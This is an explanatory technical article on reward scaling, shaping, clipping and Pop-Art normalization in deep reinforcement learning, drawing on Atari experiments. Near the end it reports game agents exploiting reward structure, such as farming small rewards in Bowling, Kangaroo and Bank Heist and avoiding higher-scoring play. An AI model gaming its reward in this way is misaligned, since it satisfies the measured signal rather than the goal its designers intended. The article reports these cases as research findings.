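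| | 4 for certain | 10 with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 5 |
| Expected square root | 2 | 1.58 |
| Expected square root, squared | 4 | 2.5 |

The gamble has the higher mean, but the certain return has the higher expected square root. Applying the inverse function after averaging restores the original units but not the original ranking, as the last row shows.

Only a straight line avoids the problem in every game. Take any three returns x < y < z. A gamble that gives z with probability p = (y − x)/(z − x) and x otherwise has a mean of exactly y, so by expected return it is as good as getting y for certain. For h to keep this tie, it must satisfy

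$$h(y) = p\,h(z) + (1-p)\,h(x)$$

which puts h(y) on the straight line between h(x) and h(z). Since this must hold for any three returns, h has the form h(G) = cG + b with c > 0, which is a positive affine function. Ignoring ties would not let in any others. If h(y) lies above the line, as it does for the square root, a slightly larger p gives a gamble that has a higher mean than y but still a lower expected h.

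In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some function of the outcomes, called a utility function. The uniqueness result in their theory of expected utility, as Skalse and colleagues note, is that positive affine changes to a utility function are the only changes that leave all these choices the same. In reinforcement learning, the return serves as the utility function. Skalse and colleagues prove that positive affine changes to the return correspond to scaling the rewards and shaping them with a potential that is equal in all starting states, apart from changes to rewards that the agent can never reach.

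An agent that maximizes its expected score is risk-neutral in points. If h flattens out for large returns, as the square root does, the agent becomes risk-averse and accepts a lower average score for more certainty. If h grows steeper, the agent seeks risk. With squared returns, it would prefer a 30% chance of 10 to a certain 4, because the average squared returns are 30 and 16, even though the gamble's average return is only 3. The function that Pohlen and colleagues use to compress action values also flattens out, so it can change preferences when outcomes are random.

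A curved function of the total can also make the best action depend on the points already scored. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its final score should take the certain 4 if it has no points yet. If it already has 100, it should gamble, because the gamble gives an average of 10.24 and the certain option gives √104, or 10.20. The policy needs the score as an input to make the best choice in both cases. An affine function avoids this dependence because the earlier points add the same amount to both options.

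The same kind of reversal can occur if the function acts only on the value of the next state. Van Hasselt and colleagues propose replacing the discounted value γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1 for positive values. In their example, one action always leads to a state worth 1. A riskier action leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise ends the episode, so its average outcome is worth twice as much. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the riskier action still has the higher value, 0.62 compared with 0.41. With p = 0.1, its value drops to 0.36, and the certain action is preferred.

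The equations can be rewritten in other ways without changing the objective. Q-learning is based on the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal value of a state in terms of the optimal values of the states that can follow it. Solving it means repeatedly averaging the values of the possible next states, adding the reward for the action, and taking the maximum over actions. An algorithm can store its results at any point in this cycle. Storing them after the maximum gives one value per state, and storing them just before it gives the Q-values.

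*Dynamic Programming Deconstructed* (Ma and Stachurski, 2019) gives a condition under which rearranging the Bellman equation still leads to optimal policies. The theory also covers objectives that penalize risk through a logarithm of averaged exponentials. Rearranging the equation for such an objective under this condition preserves the best risk-averse policy, so it cannot recover the policy with the highest average score if the two differ.

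### The complete list of harmless changes

Researchers who infer a person's goals from behavior face the same problem in reverse. Many reward functions make the same behavior optimal, so they need to know exactly which ones. Skalse and colleagues answer this for optimal policies. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies in a given environment exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

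$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here S′ is the random next state, and Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function for R₂. The condition leaves a lot of freedom, because the rewards for non-optimal actions can be as low as one likes.

Keeping the full ranking of policies is much harder than keeping only the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action gives 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise,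 a designer can make it give 5 points every time instead.

The proof in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that if two reward functions rank all policies alike, one expected return must be a positive affine function of the other. Much as with gambles, an agent could toss a coin before the game to choose between two policies, and its expected return would be the average of theirs. Both reward functions must rank these mixtures alike too, so h, which maps one expected return to the other, must be a straight line. Clipping therefore keeps the full ranking in a game only if some combination of the three changes turns the raw rewards into the clipped ones.

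Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can change the policy of some agents that deliberately choose at random. For example, an agent might pick actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their values. If the values of two actions differ by 1, the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the gap becomes 10 and the agent chooses the better action more than 99.99% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that for such policies, and for policies that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, shaping and moving reward between outcomes are harmless but scaling is not. DQN takes the action with the highest value except for a fixed share of random moves, so scaling does not affect its choice once it has learned the values.

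All of these results assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and an agent that observes the full state. DQN receives four screens rather than the console's memory, so it does not strictly meet the last condition. The classification also holds for only one environment at a time. In the example with a 50% chance of 10 points, raising the chance to 90% would raise the average of the original reward to 9, while the replacement would stay at 5.

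### Distances between reward functions

Comparing rewards number by number is a misleading way to measure how much a change alters the ranking. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes a large numerical difference but leaves the ranking the same. If all rewards are either 0.001 or −0.001, flipping their signs reverses the ranking even though the numbers barely change.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores harmless changes. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version that no potential shaping can affect:

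$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, and the other potentials cancel similarly. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

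Regret is the loss from optimizing one reward function and judging the result by another. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that is proportional to the EPIC distance, so a distance of 0 means no regret. The main assumption is that the transitions chosen for the comparison cover those that the optimal policies make. If the coverage is thin, the bound grows by a factor K. Spreading the comparison evenly over all transitions keeps K below the number of states squared times the number of actions. That limit is too large to be useful for an Atari game, whose 128 bytes of memory have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible settings.

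*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scaling, constant shifts and shaping as the policy-preserving changes that EPIC ignores. Ignoring constant shifts is correct only if the comparison treats the end of a game as a state that lasts forever and also receives the constant. If the comparison covers only steps of play, EPIC gives a distance of 0 between the original rewards and the same rewards plus 1 per step, even in the game where that bonus changed whether it was better to stop or play on.

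EPIC also evaluates transitions that cannot happen, because it draws the two random states independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this is a problem because a learned reward function can be badly wrong on transitions unlike its training data. It proposes a distance called DARD that accounts for how the environment moves from state to state.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that equal 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. One version standardizes the reward by shaping it with the value function of some fixed policy and averaging over next states, which also removes the effect of moving reward between outcomes. It then divides by a measure of size and takes the distance between the results. For any two policies where R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, the loss under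 R₁ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

where the constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the loss counts as large or small relative to what is at stake. In the choice between 200 and 2,000 points, an agent trained on clipped rewards loses 1,800 points, which is 90% of the range if the worst policy scores nothing. The EPIC bound instead depends on the size of the rewards themselves, which shaping can inflate without changing any choice.

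STARC also gives a lower bound, so a large distance means that some pair of policies must have a large loss. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can guarantee this for arbitrary environments, because in some of them actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by using the dynamics of one known environment. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

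Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates from samples were less accurate on a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of the true value of 0. The method still ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order.

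### The optimum and the learner

These theorems describe what an agent should prefer once it has learned the values exactly. An agent with limited training may behave very differently under two reward functions with the same optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the guarantee for shaping "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering exploration away from the useful parts of a game. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* interprets shaping with a fixed potential as a different choice of initial value estimates. Even multiplying rewards by a constant changes the size of a neural network's updates.

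The order of the other policies also matters when an agent doesn't learn the optimal one. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent whose reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly while it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. An agent that hasn't learned how to reach A would do the same. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the best ones.

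*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) shows on Atari how much a change can matter even when it keeps the optimal policy. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is small, a small error in the value estimates can make the agent choose the wrong action. This risk is common in video games, where the agent makes many decisions per second and a single one rarely matters much.

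Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward but risks ending up in a bad state permanently. Abstaining is better by a small amount ε. The ordinary Q-value of eating assumes that the agent eats once and then abstains forever, which makes eating look almost harmless. They change the target so that if an action leaves the state unchanged, the agent assumes it will repeat the action. Abstaining is still optimal, but the gap between the two values grows to ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly 2ε when γ = 0.99. They extended the idea to a family of update rules that preserve the optimum and tested them on 60 Atari games. The agents scored significantly higher than the original DQN after one line of its learning rule was replaced.

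## Pop-Art: adaptive normalization of learning targets

Dividing every reward in a game by the same positive number does not change the optimal policy, so in principle a designer could bring all Atari games to a common scale without clipping. Choosing that number is hard because nobody knows before training how large the values in a new game will be, and they grow as the agent learns to score. In the same 2016 paper where they measured gradients on 57 games, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". This method estimates the scale during training and uses it to normalize the learning targets instead of the rewards.

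### A running mean and scale

Each target Y is a number in points. The program keeps a running mean μ of the targets and a running mean ν of their squares, known as the second moment. After each new target it updates both:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

The scale σ is the standard deviation of recent targets. The constant β, between 0 and 1, determines how fast older targets lose weight. With β = 0.01, a target from 100 updates ago counts about 37% as much as the newest.

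The network then learns to predict the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ instead of Y. Let h(s) be the outputs of the next-to-last layer for state s. The last layer has weights w and a bias b, and its output is n(s) = w·h(s) + b. To get a prediction in points, the program reverses the normalization:

$$Q(s) = \sigma\, n(s) + \mu = \sigma\,\big(w \cdot h(s) + b\big) + \mu$$

A Q-network has one normalized output for each action. If all actions share one μ and one σ, the action with the highest normalized value also has the highest value in points.

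Suppose μ = 0 and ν = 1, so σ = 1, and a target of 1,000 arrives when β = 0.01. The new mean is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The new second moment is 0.99 + 10,000 = 10,000.99, so the new scale is √(10,000.99 − 100), or about 99.5. The normalized target is (1,000 − 10)/99.5, or about 9.95.

### Correcting the last layer

Changing μ and σ also changes the predictions, in points, for every other state. If the network's output for another state was 0.5, and this was correct, changing only μ and σ would move the prediction for that state to 99.5 × 0.5 + 10 = 59.75, although nothing had happened there. This would happen after every new target, so the network would have to keep relearning predictions that were already correct.

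Pop-Art prevents this by changing the last layer at the same moment. If the statistics change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the new weights and bias are

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Substituting these into the formula for Q(s) gives

$$\sigma'\big(w' \cdot h(s) + b'\big) + \mu' = \sigma\, w \cdot h(s) + \sigma b + \mu - \mu' + \mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(s) + b\big) + \mu$$

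The new prediction equals the old one for any h(s), so the correction is exact for every state, including those the agent has never visited. In the example, the normalized output for the other state becomes (0.5 − 10)/99.5, or about −0.095.

| | Normalized output | Prediction in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before the target of 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After it, without the correction | 0.5 | 59.75 |
| After it, with the correction | −0.095 | 0.5 |

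The method requires a linear last layer, which networks that predict values usually have. If a network lacks one, a designer can add a linear layer that initially passes its input through unchanged.

The program first updates the statistics, then corrects the last layer, and only then takes a gradient step toward the normalized target. This order matters because it puts the new scale in place before a large target first affects the weights. If the network had also predicted 0.5 for the state whose target was 1,000, the error in that step would be about 10.04 instead of 999.5.

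### Why the objective stays the same

Pop-Art subtracts a mean, and subtracting a mean from every reward can change the optimal policy. The difference lies in how the program computes the next target. Van Hasselt and colleagues used Double DQN, a version of DQN that chooses the next action with the current weights θ and evaluates it with the older copy θ⁻:

$$Y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

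The reward r and the value Q in this formula are in points. The program converts the network's output back to points before adding it to the reward, so μ and σ do not affect the sum of rewards. A perfectly trained network would still predict the expected discounted sum of raw rewards, and normalization does not change the best policy.

In the earlier example, an agent that could score 1 point every four steps preferred to end the game after the designer subtracted 0.5 from every reward. With γ = 0.99 and a game that can continue indefinitely, playing on is worth about 25 points and ending the game is worth 0. If the running mean of the targets is 50 and their scale is 20, Pop-Art normalizes these values to −1.25 and −2.5. Both are below average, but playing on still has the higher value, and the program can convert them back to 25 and 0 as required.

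The result would be very different if the program left out the conversion and used normalized outputs to compute the next target. The values would then satisfy

$$n(s) = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\, n(s')$$

This equation subtracts μ at every step and replaces the discount factor γ with γ/σ. For σ = 99.5 and γ = 0.99, the new discount factor is about 0.01, so the agent would ignore nearly everything beyond the next reward.

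*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) proves that its learning method is unaffected when a designer multiplies all rewards by a positive constant and adds another constant, but only for tasks that never end, where such a shift is harmless. Schaul and colleagues object on practical grounds that adding a constant to every reward makes a state's value depend on how long the episode will last, which the network must then also learn to predict. If the constant is large, predicting the remaining time can become most of what the network has to learn.

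### The largest possible normalized target

In the worked update, a target a thousand times the old scale came out as 9.95 after normalization. A target of a million would also have come out just under 9.95. Rearranging the update rules shows why:

$$\sigma'^2 = (1-\beta)\,\sigma^2 + \beta(1-\beta)\,(Y-\mu)^2$$

The new target raises the scale along with itself. Its distance from the new mean is (1 − β)(Y − μ), and the new scale is at least √(β(1 − β)) times |Y − μ|. Dividing one by the other gives the second proposition that van Hasselt and colleagues prove:

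$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}} \;\le\; \frac{Y-\mu'}{\sigma'} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

The largest possible normalized target is 9.95 for β = 0.01 and 100 for β = 0.0001. This limit holds for any sequence of targets, so a designer can know it without knowing how the game is scored. Reward clipping also sets a limit in advance, but it discards the sizes of the rewards.

A larger β limits the normalized targets more tightly. With β = 0.5, none can exceed 1, but each target then affects the mean and scale used to normalize it so strongly that the normalized targets are distributed very differently from the originals. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest shrinking all normalized targets by a separate constant factor instead, which lowers the limit without this distortion. They also consider setting the scale so that a fixed share of targets, such as 99%, falls between −1 and 1,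 and leave open whether the mean and variance are always the best choice.

At first, the running averages depend on arbitrary initial values. Setting β to 1 at the start and gradually lowering it to its constant value removes this dependence. Another option is to start with a high second moment, such as 10,000 or a million, so that small, noisy early targets barely change the network and most of the learning happens after the program has found a suitable scale.

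### Why large targets disturb the lower layers most

At the start of training, a target 1,600 times as large causes a weight change 1,600 times as large. Later in training, updates to the lower layers grow with the square of the score scale. The error passes back through the last layer's weights, so the update to a lower layer is proportional to the error multiplied by those weights. If a game's scores double, the errors double, and the last layer's weights must also double for the network to predict the larger values, so the updates to the lower layers quadruple. If scores are 1,000 times as large, these updates become a million times as large.

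Van Hasselt and colleagues see no good reason for updates to the lower layers to grow with the scale of the score. The lower layers recognize what is on the screen, and the last layer can supply the scale by itself. In Pop-Art, the error and the last layer's weights are both in normalized units, so each is smaller by a factor of σ, and the updates to the lower layers are smaller by a factor of σ².

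"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" proves that, under plain gradient descent, a network with Pop-Art makes exactly the same predictions as an ordinary network in which the updates to all layers below the last are divided by σ² and the last layer's updates are left alone. Optimizers such as RMSProp and Adam also rescale updates, but they divide each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, in every layer, including the last. Designers can combine these optimizers with Pop-Art.

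### A test with rare large targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested the two parts of the method on a small regression problem. A network with three hidden layers of 10 units received 16 binary digits and had to output the number they represent. The numbers were random integers from 0 to 1,023, except that every thousandth input was 16 ones, which represent 65,535. The researchers compared plain gradient descent, normalization without the correction of the last layer, and full Pop-Art. They tuned each method's settings separately and repeated each run 50 times.

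| Method | Best learning rate | Best β | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.0003 | – | Hardly improves between the large targets |
| Normalization alone | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Learns faster, but makes large errors on ordinary numbers after each large target |
| Pop-Art | 0.003 | 0.3 | Learns fast and keeps its predictions for ordinary numbers |

Plain gradient descent needed a low learning rate to stay stable on the target of 65,535, and at that rate it learned everything else too slowly. RMSProp did about as badly. Normalization alone allowed a learning rate ten times as high, but each change in the statistics also changed the network's outputs for ordinary numbers, so it worked best when the statistics changed very slowly.

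The correction removes that drawback, and Pop-Art could use a β about 3,000 times as large. By the second proposition, a normalized target cannot exceed 1.5 with this larger β, while with β = 0.0001 it can reach 100. The two parts of Pop-Art therefore depend on each other, since updating the statistics quickly protects the network from large targets only if the updates do no harm elsewhere. The regression problem is much simpler than a game, though, because the correct answers are fixed and do not depend on the network's own predictions.

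### Gradient sizes on 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of Double DQN on Atari games. The first clipped rewards and TD errors as usual, the second clipped neither, and the third used Pop-Art without clipping either. They set both the learning rate and β to 0.0001 after rough tuning. For each game, they recorded the size of the gradient throughout training and took the median.

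With Pop-Art, the medians for 95% of the games spanned less than two orders of magnitude, from roughly 1 to 20, compared with almost four with clipping and more than six with neither method. Because this range is narrow, a single learning rate can suit all of these games, even though the agent learns from raw rewards.

Pop-Art narrows the range of gradient sizes more than clipping does because it adjusts to the scale of the values being learned, which also depends on how often rewards come. Similar gradient sizes do not guarantee good play. Overall scores did not drop without clipping, but some games improved greatly and others got much worse.

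The standard deviation of the targets is still an imperfect guide to the size of the errors. Schaul and colleagues compare a sequence of returns that changes smoothly from step to step with the same returns in shuffled order. Both have the same standard deviation, so normalization divides them by the same number. But in the shuffled sequence, the value can jump between two nearly identical screens, which is harder for a network to learn and produces larger errors. Schaul and colleagues prefer to scale the TD errors directly, which also leaves the predictions in their original units.

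### One network for 57 games

In all these Atari experiments, a separate network learned each game. Differences in scale cause a further problem when one network learns all the games, because the games then compete for the same weights. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, added Pop-Art to IMPALA, an agent in which many copies play at the same time and send their experience to a central learner. They trained a single network on 57 Atari games, with each copy playing one game.

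IMPALA is an actor-critic agent. Its network outputs the probability of each action (the actor) and an estimate v(s) of the current state's value (the critic). After an action, the learner makes that action more likely if an estimate of the return, G, is higher than v(s), and less likely if it is lower. The change is proportional to G − v(s), which is measured in points, so a game with returns in the thousands changes the shared weights far more than a game with returns around 10.

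In the multi-task version of Pop-Art, the critic has a separate output for each game, and the program keeps a separate mean μᵢ and scale σᵢ for each. It corrects only the weights and bias of the output that belongs to the game in question. The actor's update uses the normalized error as well:

$$\frac{G-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s) = \frac{G - v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

The mean cancels out, leaving the original error divided by the game's scale. The learner receives the identity of the game that each piece of experience came from, but the actor does not. The agent uses only the actor during play, so it must infer the game from the screen.

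Dividing by σᵢ determines how much each game influences the shared network. Suppose σᵢ is 1,000 for one game and 1 for another, and a change to the shared weights would raise the return in the first by 100 points and lower it in the second by 2. The change would gain 98 raw points in total. After division by σᵢ, the gain is 0.1 and the loss is 2, a net loss of 1.9, so with Pop-Art the combined updates move the weights away from this change.

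Dividing a game's rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best in that game. A network large enough to play every game perfectly could therefore do so under any weighting of the games. If the network is smaller or still learning, the weighting determines which games it plays well. Van Hasselt and Hessel (2018), in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*, write that the agent judges the games "to be of equal learning value". The designers chose this; it does not follow from the scores. Equal weighting suits a benchmark that reports the median over games, where every game counts the same. If researchers judged the agent by its total points over all 57 games, it would do better to concentrate on the few games with the largest scores.

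IMPALA also receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, which encourages it to explore. Dividing the actor's errors by σᵢ changes their size relative to this bonus, so the normalization can affect how random the policy is even within one game. Hessel and colleagues tuned the bonus size, the learning rate and the cap on gradients automatically during training, both with and without Pop-Art.

The next table gives their median human-normalized scores. In tests with random starts, the game begins with a random number of idle moves, while in tests with human starts, it begins from positions that people reached in play.

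| Training rewards | Start | IMPALA | IMPALA with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | Random | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Clipped | Human | 28.5% | 101.5% |
| Raw | Random | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Raw | Human | 1.0% | 93.7% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the network learned nothing in at least half of the games. Pop-Art also nearly doubled the median from random starts when rewards were clipped, presumably because games still differ in how often they give rewards. With Pop-Art, clipping made little difference to the median. The paper's text gives a slightly lower figure, 101%, for the agent trained on raw rewards.

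The critic's extra outputs could also have helped by giving the network more capacity. To check this, Hessel and colleagues trained a version of IMPALA with a separate critic output for each game but no normalization. It did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, both with and without clipping, so the improvement came from the normalization.

The running statistics differed widely between games. The mean target rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training, along with the agent's scores. A scale fixed in advance for each of these games could not have suited both the early and the late values.

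Unlike the 2016 version, the implementation takes the gradient step before it updates the statistics and corrects the last layer. A sudden large target is therefore normalized with the old statistics, and the limit on normalized targets does not hold for the first update that uses it. Hessel and colleagues found the original order unnecessary in their experiments.

The network processed about 11.4 billion frames, the same total as 57 separate DQN agents with 200 million each. The published frame count covers only one of the 24 such networks that the automatic tuning ran in parallel. The comparison with IMPALA without Pop-Art is still fair, because that agent had the same tuning.

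Hessel and colleagues found a smaller improvement on DmLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments such as mazes. The mean human-normalized score, with each task capped at 100%, rose from 60.6% to 73.5%. A function had already compressed large rewards in these tasks, so this result provides little evidence about learning from raw rewards.

### Very large and very small rewards

In theory, Pop-Art should work equally well whether rewards are very large or very small. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this in Catch, a simple game where the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo trained A2C, another actor-critic method, with and without Pop-Art and with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Each version had 12 training runs of 116,000 steps. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

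| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

When rewards were multiplied by 1,000, A2C learned nothing on its own but played almost perfectly with Pop-Art. It did not learn with or without Pop-Art when rewards were multiplied by 0.001. At the original scale, Pop-Art made the agent slightly worse.

The optimal policy is the same in all three cases, so the failure at the small scale is a failure of learning. Luo checked every update at that scale and found that σ was always above the lower limit that programs place on it to avoid dividing by zero. This rules out one obvious explanation, that σ was stuck at the limit and kept the normalized targets too small.

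Luo does not identify the cause, but a plausible one is the bonus for randomness, whose weight was 0.01 at every reward scale. If Pop-Art normalized only the critic's targets and left the actor's errors in raw units, rewards of 0.001 would have been too small to outweigh the bonus, and the agent would have kept moving at random. Other recent work applies Pop-Art only to the critic. *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026), for example, normalizes the critic's targets with Pop-Art, including the correction of the last layer, and normalizes the actor's errors in a separate step. The multi-task version of IMPALA divides the actor's errors by σᵢ, which would remove this obstacle.

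Catch also has only one size of reward at a time. A single mean and scale cannot make small rewards stand out in a game that also gives very large ones. In later experiments, Pop-Art failed for this reason in Asterix and an artificial game named Ponglantis.

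## How play changed when agents saw unclipped scores

Van Hasselt and colleagues also compared Double DQN's scores on 57 Atari games under the usual reward clipping with its scores when Pop-Art replaced clipping and the agent could tell large rewards from small ones.

The researchers trained a separate network on each game for 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed. They then averaged the raw score of each game's best network over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes.

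### Scores on 57 games

The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalized score was +0.4 percentage points and the mean difference was +34. Scores on some individual games changed far more. The table shows examples, with the last column calculated from the published raw scores.

| Game | Random | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art, unclipped | Change in human-normalized score (points) |
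|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 | +1,920 |
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 106,056 | 340,076 | +1,447 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 | +440 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 | +42 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 | +34 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 | +25 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 | −36 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 | −209 |
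| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 | −621 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 | −17,977 |

The agent's performance rose from a third of human level to almost five times human level in Centipede, but fell from about six times human level to slightly below random play in Star Gunner.

The median difference comes from Pitfall, where the clipped agent averaged −29.9 points and the Pop-Art agent −2.6. Neither had learned to play the game, so the median shows only that gains and losses were about equally common. The 32 games also include Montezuma's Revenge, where both agents scored 0.

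The published mean does not follow from the published raw scores. In Video Pinball, the human scored only 1,411 points more than the random player, so the Pop-Art agent's loss of about 254,000 points is a drop of almost 18,000 percentage points. With that drop included, the mean difference is about −260 percentage points. Setting the random player's Video Pinball score to 0 gives +34 percentage points, so van Hasselt and colleagues probably used 0 instead of the score in their table.

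The mean difference is about +60 without Video Pinball, and close to zero if Gopher and Atlantis are also excluded. The claim that Pop-Art did slightly better on average therefore depends on which of these three games are counted. The results support the weaker claim that an agent trained on raw rewards can do about as well in a typical game as one trained on clipped rewards.

### Ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

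In Ms. Pac-Man, the player clears a maze of pellets while avoiding ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after eating a special pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that the clipped agent did not prioritize ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored 83% more.

Their paper gives 25 points for a pellet and at least 100 for a ghost, but these figures are imprecise. A later article by van Hasselt and Hessel gives 10 points for a pellet and 200 to 1,600 for a ghost. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also gives 10 points for a pellet, and 100 for a cherry.

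Eating four ghosts in a row earns 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. The total, 3,000, equals the score for 300 pellets. After clipping, the four ghosts are worth the same as four pellets. An agent that chases a ghost for three seconds makes 45 decisions to earn one unit of training reward, when it could usually earn several units by eating nearby pellets. Van Hasselt and Hessel describe a video in which the clipped agent eats only pellets and never chases ghosts.

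However, a higher score in this game does not require unclipped rewards. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports 6,091 points in Ms. Pac-Man for Rainbow-IQN, a stronger DQN-type agent trained on clipped rewards. A better learning algorithm can evidently make up for a less accurate reward, though the comparison with 4,964 is rough because the test conditions differed.

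### The mothership in Time Pilot

Time Pilot is an airplane shooting game in which destroying a mothership takes the player to the next level. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, earning many points at once. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the clipped agent's strategy safer and note that it earned more points in the long run, 8,339 compared with 4,870.

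They suggest that the discount factor is one reason. Both agents used γ = 0.99, which they estimate limited the agents to pursuing rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. At 15 decisions per second, a reward 12 seconds away keeps 16% of its weight, and one a minute away keeps about 0.01%. If advancing quickly makes the game harder and shortens it, nearly all of the lost points come too late to influence the agent.

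The clipped agent had the same discount factor, so the short horizon can't explain the difference without the reward sizes. In a simplified example, a player can either earn 3,000 points immediately and then lose the game, or earn 100 points every second for a minute before losing.

| | 3,000 points at once | 100 points every second for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Raw return, γ = 0.99 | 3,000 | 615 |
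| Raw return, γ = 0.999 | 3,000 | 3,926 |
| Clipped return, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 6.1 |

With raw rewards and γ = 0.99, the agent should take the 3,000 points, although this halves its final score. Clipping reverses this preference because the 3,000 points then count as one reward, against 60 for the alternative. Raising γ to 0.999 also reverses it. The clipped agent chooses better here only because clipping happens to offset the heavy discounting.

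One reviewer of the paper by van Hasselt and colleagues objected that a discount factor of 0.99 is high and does not seem myopic. It is high for a task with a few dozen steps, but it gives a horizon of about 100 steps, which pass in under seven seconds in Atari. Another reviewer asked for the discount factor to be tuned, which would have tested whether myopia explains the agents' play. The paper reports results only for 0.99, so that explanation is plausible but untested.

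### Repetitive play in other games

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* describes similar behavior in Bowling. Its agents, trained on clipped rewards, learned to avoid strikes and spares because knocking down a few pins at a time brings more separate rewards. The raw scores from van Hasselt and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their Pop-Art agent scored 102, and their clipped agent scored 68.

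The paper also reports that in Kangaroo, its agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. In Bank Heist, the agent kept collecting a bonus that reappears whenever the level changes, until time ran out.

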